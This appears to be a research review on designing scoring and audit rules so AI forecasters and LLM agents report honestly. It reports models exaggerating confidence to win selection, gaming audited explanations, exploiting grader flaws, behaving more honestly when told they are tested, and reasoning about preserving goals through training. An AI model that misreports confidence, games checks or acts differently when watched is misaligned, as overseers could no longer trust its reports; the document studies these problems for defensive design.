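For other questions, the answer may mislead the people who read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

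Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so a forecast that assumes no one will read it describes the wrong situation. But if the oracle must instead give a forecast that stays accurate after people read it, several forecasts often qualify. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the oracle gave them. By picking one, the oracle sets the company's chance of success, and it could learn to pick whichever suits its own aims.

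Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. The oracle reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of it. For the sound bank, this set contains only 5%. A variant also includes every individual forecast that would come true if reported, which adds 90%. The fixed rule removes the oracle's choice, but the set may give depositors very little information, and Heitzig notes that sets are difficult to elicit with proper scoring rules.

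Another approach is to keep the effects of answers out of training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor that learns to explain a fixed set of data, so nothing that happens because people read its answers is ever used as a reward. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm by systematically underestimating danger, provided certain assumptions about the training process hold. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse, and the design is incomplete. For example, one step has to separate facts from people's claims, and they specify what that step must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

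The best solution is often to ask a more specific question. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecast of the epidemic can be correct if officials ask for two probabilities, one with distancing and one without. The correct answers are 0% and 100%, whatever officials then decide. The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action named in the question. Philanthropists asking about colds in 2040 could ask for the chance of success with their funding and without it, but they will see only one of the two outcomes.

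### Decision markets

A decision market collects forecasts for each possible action, and the sponsor uses them to choose an action. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market's current forecast is a 60% chance of finishing a project on time for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. The market pays for improvements on the previous forecast, and cancels all payments for forecasts about the developer who isn't hired.

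If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the forecast for B was already right. If the expert instead lowers B's figure to 65%, the manager hires A. The expert then earns an average Brier reward of 0.01 for correcting A's forecast, and the false figure for B is never scored.

Chen and colleagues solve this by choosing the action at random, giving every action some chance, and dividing each score by the chance of the action taken. This division is called inverse-probability weighting. The table shows the expert's expected payment if the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other developer 10% of the time.

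| How the manager hires and pays | Honest report (A 70%, B 80%) | False report (A 70%, B 65%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the better forecast | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hires 90/10, plain scores | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Hires 90/10, scores divided by the chance of hiring | 0.01 | −0.0125 |

Randomising isn't enough without the division, because the false report still makes the manager more likely to hire A, where the expert has something to gain.

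In this example, hiring A 10% of the time lowers the chance of finishing on time only slightly, from 80% to 79%. Hiring A less often lowers it even less but makes the payments larger. If the manager hires A and A finishes on time, the expert earns 0.7 when the chance of hiring A was 10%, and 7 when it was 1%. If A is late, the expert owes 1.3 or 13, respectively.

Chen and colleagues prove that the sponsor's possible loss grows without limit as the smallest chance given to any action approaches zero. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that the sponsor can choose the exact chances after seeing the final forecasts, provided that the experts trust it to give every action some chance and to weight the scores correctly.

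That trust may be hard to earn. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to risk hiring the slower developer isn't credible. The problem is worse when one of the actions could be disastrous, since few governments would let a bank collapse one time in a hundred to give their forecasters a reason to report honestly.

### Always taking the better action

A sponsor who needs only a good recommendation can pay the expert according to the result. If the manager pays 1 for a project that finishes on time, the expert expects 0.8 from hiring B and 0.7 from hiring A, so the expert recommends B. This payment doesn't reward accurate probabilities, because the expert could also get B hired by saying 75%. Boeken and colleagues prove that adding a small proper score for the chosen action fixes this, as long as the score is too small to outweigh the difference between the best action and the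 others. Unlike using a scoring rule alone, paying by result requires the sponsor to put a value on every outcome.

Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the reward for predictability. The sponsor penalises only the squared difference between the forecast and the probability it produces, so the penalty is zero whenever the two match. The forecaster then neither gains nor loses by causing a run on the weaker bank. The sponsor needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and action to estimate the resulting probability, so the method suits a forecast given to many similar banks better than one about a single bank.

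In Hudson's solution, two forecasters compete by answering the same questions, and each receives its own score minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the manager towards an easier prediction, because that raises both scores equally. If one forecaster understates B's chances and the other reports them honestly, a manager who goes by the more favourable forecast for each developer will still hire B, and the dishonest forecaster will lose. Hudson proves that the sponsor picks the best action in every equilibrium without randomising, assuming that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

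Hudson also tested this in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the choice towards predictable actions, and their overall accuracy across all actions fell. Models trained to compete became more accurate and led to better decisions. Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned to do it.

The method depends on the two forecasters competing with each other. Their rewards always add up to zero, so two copies of one model that cared about their combined reward would gain nothing by being honest and could work together to steer the sponsor without losing any reward.

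## Language-model agents under random audits

In a decision market, an expert may lie to influence which developer the manager hires. Forecasters who compete for the job themselves have a more direct reason to lie. Systems that combine several language models can create this competition. Each model submits work with its confidence that the work is good, and a coordinator uses only the submissions with the highest confidence.

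*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* studies such a system, in which six models search the web for documents that answer a question. Each model submits its documents and a probability that they are relevant, and a platform uses the submissions from the top two. The platform then checks each submission's relevance with probability ε, including the submissions it didn't use. Its task is easier than the manager's because it can check unused documents, while the manager can't find out how the developer who wasn't hired would have done. The platform can therefore always choose the top two, without the occasional random choices that a decision market needs.

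### Why a proper score is not enough

Suppose that selection is worth b to an agent, perhaps because it brings more users or more influence. An agent that believes its chance of being right is q may need to report q + d to reach the top two. If the platform also pays a Brier reward with weight η, the exaggeration costs an average of η·d², so it pays whenever

b > η·d².

With η = 1, a benefit of 0.04 can lead an agent to exaggerate by up to 0.2, for example by reporting 0.7 when it believes the probability is 0.5.

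No finite weight makes honesty optimal in every case, because the agent gets the whole benefit on crossing the cutoff, while a small exaggeration lowers its expected score by almost nothing. A large weight does limit how far an agent will exaggerate. With η = 100, the same benefit of 0.04 makes it worthwhile to exaggerate by at most 0.02, so an agent can displace an honest rival only if the rival is at most 0.02 more likely to be right. But if the platform checks 2% of submissions and divides the score by the check probability, it must pay up to 5,000 for a checked report to offset that benefit.

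### Cancelling the benefit and charging for displacement

The simplest remedy is to deduct b from every selected agent's payment and still pay the weighted score (z/ε)·η·S(r, y). The deduction cancels the benefit and leaves only the score, so the proof for weighted random checks applies. The study calls this compensated proper scoring and credits it to Craig Boutilier (2011).

Its own proposal, Audited Pivot Scoring, has four parts:

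1. Deduct the selection benefit.
2. If the platform checks a selected submission and finds it relevant, pay the value of the agent's position, divided by ε.
3. Charge each selected agent for displacing others. The charge is the difference between the total value that the other agents could have provided without it and the value they provide now, judged by their own reports.
4. Pay the weighted proper score on every checked submission, whether or not the platform selected it.

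For example, suppose there is one position worth 1. Ann believes her submission has a 0.5 chance of being relevant, and Bob reports 0.6. Selection brings a benefit of 1, as in the study's web experiments, and η is 1. The table shows Ann's average total, including the benefit.

| Payment rule | Ann reports 0.5 | Ann reports 0.7 | Gain from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit only | 0 | 1 | +1 |
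| Benefit plus Brier reward | 0.75 | 1.71 | +0.96 |
| Compensated scoring | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.75 | 0.61 | −0.14 |

Under Audited Pivot Scoring, taking the position from Bob adds an average of 0.5 to Ann's score for relevance and subtracts 0.6 for displacing him. She gains from taking it only if the probability that her submission is relevant is higher than the one Bob reported, which is also when the platform should prefer hers. Without the fourth part, she would have no reason to report 0.5 instead of 0.3, since Bob wins either way. In one of the study's cases, every report from 0.01 to 0.36 was equally good for an agent that believed the probability was 0.165.

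Both remedies make honesty a dominant strategy, so the displacement charge adds nothing for an agent that calculates perfectly. It is meant to increase the penalty for mistakes that change the selection. In the web searches, even the best report that changed the selection lowered an agent's score by an average of 0.335 under compensated scoring and 0.646 under Audited Pivot Scoring.

The guarantees assume that agents are risk-neutral, care only about the current round and can't alter their submissions to suit the payment rule. They don't cover collusion. The platform must also know exactly how much selection is worth to an agent, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. If the benefit is money from the platform, the platform can stop paying it. It must make a deduction for benefits it can't withhold, such as exposure to users, and these are harder to value.

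If the true benefit is 1.05 and the platform deducts 1, the remaining 0.05 makes it worthwhile to exaggerate by up to 0.22 under compensated scoring. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, an agent competing for a position worth 1 gains from exaggerating only if its belief is within about 0.05 of its rival's report. In the study's simulations with 5% errors in the deduction, Audited Pivot Scoring produced the honest selection 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% for compensated scoring. Both produced it every time when the deduction was exact.

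### Results with language models

The researchers ran two copies each of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 200 web queries. They held each model's documents and initial confidence fixed, then asked for a final confidence under three conditions. The models had no tool for calculating payoffs.

| Payoff described to the model | Average change in confidence, relative to no payoff | Agents below the cutoff that rose above it | Average distance from initial confidence |
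|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.185 |
| Selection only | +0.218 | 95.8% | 0.387 |
| Selection plus Brier reward | +0.070 | 51.6% | 0.225 |

The cutoff is set from the initial reports, so an agent that crosses it may still not be selected if its rivals exaggerate too. The Brier reward reduced exaggeration by about two thirds, but half of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. Even so, the agents showed more restraint than the payoffs justified. Selection was worth 1 and an agent could lose at most 1 by exaggerating, so one that maximized its expected payoff would have crossed the cutoff almost every time. Just repeating the question changed the models' answers by 0.185 on average (last column), so much of the change in the bottom row may be noise.

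In a second experiment, each model could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every allowed report. The tool didn't mark the best one, and the model still chose what to report.

| Payment rule, with the tool | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents crossing the cutoff | Queries with the honest selection | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection plus Brier reward | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% | 0.729 |
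| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 0.412 |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 0.403 |

Both remedies worked well. The simpler one, compensated scoring, kept reports closer to the models' initial beliefs. It also led to the same selection as honest reports more often, by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5). Models chose the report with the highest expected payoff more often too, 94% of the time compared with 87%, perhaps because payoffs under compensated scoring are easier to compare.

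Audited Pivot Scoring had a slightly lower squared error, but this doesn't show that the models were more honest. Their initial beliefs had an error of 0.414, so their reports became more accurate by departing from those beliefs. These errors are all far worse than 0.25, the error from always answering 50%. DeepSeek's beliefs had an error of 0.138, but both Qwen models' errors were above 0.5. A payment rule can make a model report inaccurate beliefs honestly without making them useful.

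Under the faulty rule, seeing the payoffs seems to have made the models less honest. The share crossing the cutoff was 51.6% without the tool and 75.3% with it. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with models exploiting a bad rule more fully when they understand it better.

The study's strongest results come from replays in which an optimiser, not a language model, chose the reports. In one replay, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database faults, and the platform passed on two diagnoses. Replacing the Brier reward with Audited Pivot Scoring raised the success rate from 63% to 91%. This confirms that the rule works for an agent that follows its incentives exactly.

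In the replays, good calibration also didn't seem to protect against strategic reporting. When selection was valuable and the only other payment was the Brier reward, DeepSeek's reports moved furthest from its beliefs, by 0.668 compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen models. The researchers caution that this doesn't show DeepSeek is more strategic, because the size of the distortion depends on how far a belief is from the cutoff. An accurate agent with modest confidence may need to exaggerate more to compete with overconfident rivals.

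The researchers did not test either remedy on language models without the payoff tool. The results therefore show that models can follow these rules when software does the arithmetic, but not that they would do so unaided.

### What rare checks do to the payments

The language models faced a check probability of 30%. To measure the effect of other rates, the researchers kept the optimiser's reports fixed and repeated only the random draws. At a 10% check rate, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as under full checking for the web searches, and 30 times as high for the database task. The platform checked none of the six agents in more than half of the rounds, as expected, since the probability of no checks in a round is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

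The variance grows in proportion to 1/ε, apart from a constant. By this formula, it would be about 80 times as high in the web searches with 2% checks and about 160 times as high in the database task. The platform would check nobody in 89% of rounds.

These figures describe the payments, not the models' behaviour. The tool had already averaged over the draw, so the models never had to weigh a small chance of a large payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a correction for risk aversion, proposed by Fang and colleagues (2010), that a sponsor can use if it knows how an agent values money. If the agent's utility is the square root of its payment, the sponsor can pay the square of the Brier reward, which makes the agent's utility equal to the original reward. This also works with random checks, but nobody knows whether a language model has a stable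 attitude to risk that a sponsor could correct for.

### Paying unchecked claims at face value

An unchecked report can earn rewards other than selection. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* considers a home exam on which students report their own marks and can cheat freely. The teacher can retest some of them in class, but must grade everyone and give each student who isn't retested at least the mark they reported.

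Applying a proper score only to the people who are checked rewards exaggeration. Suppose the teacher retests 20% of the class, gives them the Brier reward and gives everyone else the mark they claim. A student who exaggerates by d loses an average of 0.2 × d² and gains an average of 0.8 × d, so every student does best to claim full marks. If the teacher multiplies the retested students' scores by five, the average loss rises to d², but students still do best to exaggerate by 0.4, so one who expects to get 0.5 claims 0.9.

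The paper proves, for a closely related score, that changing the chance of a retest doesn't help unless the teacher retests everyone. A student with no ability who claims a small mark d loses about d² if retested and gains d otherwise. Unless a retest is certain, the student gains on average by claiming a small enough d. The proof then shows that higher claims need at least as high a chance of a retest, so the teacher must retest everyone.

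The solution is to adjust the grades of retested and unchecked students together. In the simplest version, a student who reports r faces a retest with probability r. An unchecked student gets r + 0.25, and a retested student gets 2s − 0.75, where s is the new result. A student whose true average is t then expects

r(2t − 0.75) + (1 − r)(r + 0.25) = t² + 0.25 − (r − t)².

Honesty maximises this, and an honest student's average grade is never below t. But the teacher must retest half the class if ability is evenly spread, and must be willing to give grades as low as −0.75. To retest fewer students without making the grades more generous, the teacher must set larger penalties.

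Verification requires far fewer checks when a retest reveals a student's true mark exactly. The teacher can give everyone at least 0.6 without a check, retest a student who claims r > 0.6 with probability (r − 0.6)/r, and give a zero to anyone whose claim was false. A student who claims 0.8 then has a 25% chance of a retest. If the claim is false, their expected grade is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which they could have had without lying. The paper proves that rules of this form achieve the best possible balance between checking and overgrading. On the distribution of SAT scores, retesting 20% of students would keep average overgrading below 5% of the grade. A sponsor of forecasts can't use this method, because a single outcome doesn't reveal what probability the forecaster believed.

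None of this contradicts the case for random checks, because an audit lottery pays nothing for unchecked forecasts. But a platform that gives confident agents more influence rewards unchecked claims, even if it pays no money for them. It has to cancel that reward, as compensated scoring does, or account for it when designing the checks and payments. The paper offers only theory and calculations, and nobody has tested its rules on people or AI agents.

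### Audits that follow the report

The home exam shows that a sponsor can safely check some claims more often than others if it designs the payments to match. Zhang and colleagues studied a case where the payments didn't match, though they tested explanations, not forecasts. Models rated how much each part of the input influenced their answers, and checking the parts with the highest ratings rewarded the models for reporting zero.

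Suppose that altering a part changes the answer half the time, so the honest rating is 0.5. The auditor runs only three tests, so its measurement is imprecise and even an honest rating has an average squared error of 0.25/3 = 0.083. A rating of zero would have an average squared error of 0.333 if the auditor tested the part, but under this policy the auditor never tests a part rated zero.

Reserving 10% of the budget for tests that ignored the ratings made a simulated agent almost entirely truthful, but the reserve needed depends on how noisy the test results are. If every part has a true influence of 0.5 and the auditor runs three tests on each, honest ratings score better than all zeros only when the reserve exceeds 25%. With ten tests, the threshold is 9%. The 10% reserve probably worked in the simulation because many parts either always or never changed the answer, so their test results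 had little noise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five Qwen and DeepSeek models, but only under audits that followed the ratings completely or ignored them completely. The evidence for the 10% reserve therefore comes from the simulated agent alone. The models chose from a menu that included the truthful ratings, all zeros and inflated ratings. When the menu showed each option's expected reward, they almost always chose all zeros if audits followed the ratings and the truthful ratings if audits ignored them. This is a weak test of strategic behaviour, because the models were prompted to pick the option with the highest reward shown.

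When the models saw only a description of the audit policy and had to work out the rewards themselves, they chose the truthful option much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they moved in the predicted direction, giving more zeros when audits followed the ratings. The effect was clearer for the two strongest models over 20 rounds.

Even with no audit incentive, the models' explanations were often inaccurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.965 on arithmetic problems but 0.709 on questions about social bias and 0.458 on common-sense questions. They would have scored at least 0.75 by rating every part 0.5. Some of the error may come from the measurement, since the auditor compared the wording of answers and could have mistaken a rephrasing for a change. Even so, an auditor that treats every wrong rating as a lie will misjudge many of them.

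### Whether models follow the incentives they are told about

Models can also exaggerate when nobody scores their reports. In *The Confidence Game*, by Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), a language model plays an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. Before each of two rounds, the agent reports high or low confidence, and the user decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. She must delegate the task to find out whether the agent can do it, so reporting low confidence protects the agent from a check.

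The researchers told the model its true chance of success, so any false report was a choice and not a misjudgment. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In a further test with real mathematics questions, the model was right 72.6% of the time. It was overconfident by 0.096 when asked directly and by 0.192 when playing the game. The game also made its confidence less informative, as the gap in confidence between its right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139.

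The model exaggerated less than theory predicts. When the best strategy was to claim high confidence every time, it did so on about 72% of the difficult tasks. Arghal and colleagues also asked it what payoffs it expected, and it estimated that users would accept a report of high confidence only 68% of the time, when they always would. It chose the report that was better by its own estimates 95% of the time. The models in the audit experiments similarly acted on payoffs they could see but struggled to work out payoffs themselves.

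Other models barely reacted to penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a correct answer and nothing for declining to answer, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered almost everything. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%, and its decisions to answer or decline were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

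These results are a problem for the proposal in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that tests should state in their instructions how confident a model must be before it answers. Stating the threshold may not be enough, at least for models from 2025. But the models' stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty. Honest reporting requires this, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Wang and colleagues found that software could improve the results by applying the threshold to the confidence the model had already reported.

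Betting may reveal confidence more naturally. In a pilot experiment with fictional money, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) found that a model was correct on about 99% of its largest bets and much less often on its smallest. The incentive to win money improved accuracy only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

The evidence may be mixed because models respond to incentives that favour what they already tend to do. The benefit of being selected encourages confident answers, while a heavy penalty favours declining to answer, which models rarely do. Alternatively, the benefit of selection may be obvious, while finding the right response to a penalty takes some calculation. The studies used different models and tasks, so they can't show which explanation is right. Either would be a problem for a platform that relies on rare checks to restrain agents competing for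 selection.

A developer can instead train a model on the scores, so the model doesn't need to understand the scoring rule. The choice of rule may then matter more than theory suggests. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used five strictly proper scoring rules to train models on news questions that resolved within 7 to 90 days. After limited training, the models behaved differently depending on the rule.

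## When an AI can tell which answers will be checked

In the audits of language-model agents, every submission was equally likely to be checked. A sponsor of forecasts will find that hard to arrange, because some questions cost far more to settle than others. If forecasters can guess which questions the sponsor will settle, the checks give them no reason to be honest or do any work on the rest.

### Checks that follow the cost

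Suppose a sponsor puts 10,000 questions to an AI forecaster and checks 200. All 200 come from 1,000 questions that are easy to settle, such as those about official statistics due next month. Settling each of the other 9,000 would take a new survey, a replication or a long wait. The average check probability is 2%, so the sponsor multiplies the score of each checked forecast by 50.

This works as intended if the forecaster sees no difference between the questions. But a forecaster that recognises the cheap ones knows that each has a 20% chance of a check and that the others have none. Suppose every event looks like a 50/50 bet at first, and that $8 of research would move the forecast to about 28% or 72%, raising the expected Brier reward from 0.75 to 0.80. The forecaster researches the 1,000 cheap questions and answers 50% to the other 9,000. Its checked forecasts then average about 0.80,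 but its average over all the questions is

0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.755.

The forecaster's measured lead over a constant answer of 50% is ten times its real lead. Settling all 1,000 cheap questions would make the 0.80 figure more precise, but the sponsor would still know nothing about its accuracy on the other 9,000. A forecaster that gained anything from sounding optimistic could score much lower than 0.75 on those questions without affecting its measured score.

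In general, the forecaster's own estimate of the check probability takes the place of the true one. Let π(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to a check on question x, and let ε(x) be the number by which the sponsor divides the score. If the forecaster thinks the draw is independent of the outcome, its expected reward for report r is

(π(x)/ε(x)) · E[S(r, y)].

The ratio π(x)/ε(x) is the effective weight of the score. When it is 1, the incentive is as strong as under full checking, and when it is 0, there is no incentive.

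A forecaster can do most of the damage even if it can only roughly guess which answers will be checked. Suppose it sorts the questions into cheap and costly and is right 90% of the time about each group. It then marks 1,800 questions as cheap, half of them wrongly, and 8,200 as costly. In the table, the sponsor is assumed to pay $200 times the Brier reward, before multiplying by 50 for a check.

| What the forecaster can tell | Its estimate of the check probability | Effective weight | Expected gain from $8 of research |
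|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 1 | $10 |
| Question is certainly cheap | 20% | 10 | $100 |
| Question is certainly costly | 0% | 0 | $0 |
| Question is probably cheap | 10% | 5 | $50 |
| Question is probably costly | 0.24% | 0.12 | $1.22 |

Research is no longer worth the effort on 8,200 of the 10,000 questions. The clues are also easy to find, as they were in SCORE. A language model can notice that a deadline is distant or that no organization collects the figures.

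### Evidence that models recognise tests

The newest models often consider whether they are being tested, and sometimes how their answers will be scored. The evidence for this doesn't come from forecasting, and it doesn't measure whether a model can tell which forecasts will be scored.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

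A forecaster that took every question for a test would not weaken random checks, because its π would be high everywhere and it would have a reason to be careful on every question. The danger is a forecaster that can tell tests from ordinary use. A 96% rate of suspicion in tests doesn't show that a forecaster can do this unless we also know the rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model, comes closer to measuring an effect. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32%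 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

One such estimate comes from a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same statement, the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated 53% of the time, down from 57%. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

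On a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next most honest model. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task whose grader had unintended flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. Anyone who judged the model by the traps alone would have overrated its honesty, much as the sponsor overrates a forecaster that makes an effort only on questions that are cheap to check.

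Models also reason about what a grader will reward. OpenAI calls this metagaming and saw elaborate examples by the end of training focused on capabilities. A model may correctly notice that it is in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions. A forecaster could also misjudge π, so a sponsor can't assume that the forecaster's estimate matches the true check probability.

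*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a case from Fable 5.2's training in which the model knew that the published answer to a question was wrong but suspected that it would still be graded as correct. The model reasoned, correctly, that an honest answer would score worse. Forecasters who expected Van Nostrand to make a mistake would have faced the same choice between answering honestly and scoring well.

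Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will shape future models, without being prompted to and on tasks that did not mention training. In the examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. A forecaster that reasoned this way might stay honest on a question it expected nobody to check. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use similar reasoning to preserve bad goals, by behaving well only where it expected training to follow.

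### Calculated payoffs and trained habits

The formula with π describes a model that predicts the reward for each answer. A model may instead follow habits that past rewards reinforced. Promises about checks have no effect on such a model, because its answers depend on the habits it learned from the questions that were scored.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. They used a common training method that illustrates what rare checks would do. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

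If a sponsor using this method randomly chose questions and checked either all the answers to a question or none, every answer to an unchecked question would earn zero. None would be above average, so the model would learn nothing from that question. Training with 2% checks would therefore be like training on the checked questions alone, and the sponsor would have to ask 2.6 million questions to match the experiment's 52,000 scored ones. A batch of 50 questions would contain no checked question 36% of the time.

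Drawing individual answers to check would be worse than drawing whole questions. A poor forecast with a Brier reward of 0.51 would receive 25.5 if drawn, while better but undrawn answers to the same question received nothing, so training would reinforce the poor one. These errors cancel out on average, but only over a very large number of questions. Drawing whole questions takes no more checking, since one outcome settles every answer to a question.

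Training can also cancel the weights. The standard form of the method divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which removes any multiplier. Suppose a sponsor checks questions that are cheap to check 20% of the time and costly ones 1% of the time, with multipliers of 5 and 100 to even out their influence. After the division, all checked questions have the same influence, so a cheap question counts 20 times as much as a costly one on average. Chandak and colleagues left out the division for a different reason, to keep training stable when rewards vary little. A sponsor who relies on inverse-probability weighting would need to leave it out too.

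Even when every question is scored, a proper score can provide little training signal on hard questions. Chandak and colleagues asked models for an answer and a probability q that the answer was right, and adapted the Brier score to give 1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A model that believes its answer has probability p of being right does best to report q = p, which gives it an expected score of p². Improving a guess from a 5% to a 10% chance of being right therefore raises the expected score by only 0.0075. They found that training on this score alone discouraged exploration on hard questions, while rewarding accuracy alone harmed calibration, so they combined the two.

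Whether good habits carry over to unchecked questions is harder to predict. Researching every question and researching only those that look checkable earn the same reward on checked questions, so the reward can't train a model to prefer the first. Training on unchecked questions doesn't make a model careless if they earn no reward, but it may if something else scores them, such as the immediate grader in Arun's example or a penalty for long reasoning.

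The experiment's results are somewhat encouraging. Chandak and colleagues tested the model on events from May to August 2025, using different news sources from those in training. Its accuracy and calibration improved enough to match those of much larger models. Calibration also improved on popular benchmarks outside forecasting, and long-term forecasts became more consistent with one another. Consistency is useful because a sponsor can test it without knowing the outcomes, but a model's forecasts about 2040 can be consistent and still be wrong.

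These gains still come from a narrow range of questions, all of which a news article could settle. An automatic filter rejected 60% of the candidate questions, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and a later step removed questions with numerical answers. When the researchers left in questions whose wording gave away the answer, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints.

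A developer could test directly whether an AI forecaster does less research when the answer looks hard to check. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This habit could be one such trait, and the developer could track it during training by counting searches.

### Prizes for first place

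Prizes for rank also do more harm when checks are rare. Suppose 20 forecasters compete for one prize, and all believe each event has a probability of 0.7. If all report 0.7, they tie, and each has a 5% chance of the prize. If one instead reports 0.9 on every question, it wins whenever more than 80% of the checked events happen. The table gives the chance of this if the events are independent.

| Questions asked | Questions checked (2%) | Chance that reporting 0.9 wins |
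|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 70% |
| 200 | 4 | 24% |
| 1,200 | 24 | 11% |
| 4,200 | 84 | 1.6% |

Exaggerating to 0.9 lowers the expected score by 0.04 per question in every row, but it raises the chance of winning the prize in every row except the last. Luck affects the result more when few questions are checked, and a forecaster who exaggerates needs luck to win. Luck also matters more when the questions all depend on one event, such as an election.

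Checking more questions narrows the range of exaggerated reports that improve a forecaster's chance of winning, but doesn't eliminate it. With n checked questions, a forecaster is more likely to win by reporting up to about 1.5/√n above 0.7 than by being honest. The limit is 0.86 with 84 checks and 0.81 with 200. A report only slightly above 0.7 beats the honest forecasters nearly half the time, however many questions the sponsor checks. Rivals who expect this exaggeration have to exaggerate further.

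Multiplying the scores by 1/ε doesn't help when every question has the same ε, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The simplest solution is to pay for scores instead of rank. A sponsor with a single prize can award it by lottery, giving each of m forecasters a chance of

(1/m) × (1 + own average Brier reward − average Brier reward of the others).

These chances add up to 1, and each forecaster's chance rises in proportion to its own score, so a forecaster maximises its chance of winning by reporting honestly. In the example, reporting 0.9 lowers that chance from 5% to 4.8%. But the lottery rewards skill only weakly, since even a perfect forecaster among 20 has at most a 10% chance of winning.

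### Keeping every question at risk

If the sponsor draws the questions to check only after forecasters have submitted their reports, nobody can leak the list to them beforehand. The sponsor can also publish each question's check probability in advance, along with a rule for selecting questions from the numbers of a later public lottery, so that outsiders can verify the draw. But if all the checks come from the 1,000 questions that are cheap to check, a late draw doesn't stop a forecaster from exploiting the knowledge that the other 9,000 won't be checked.

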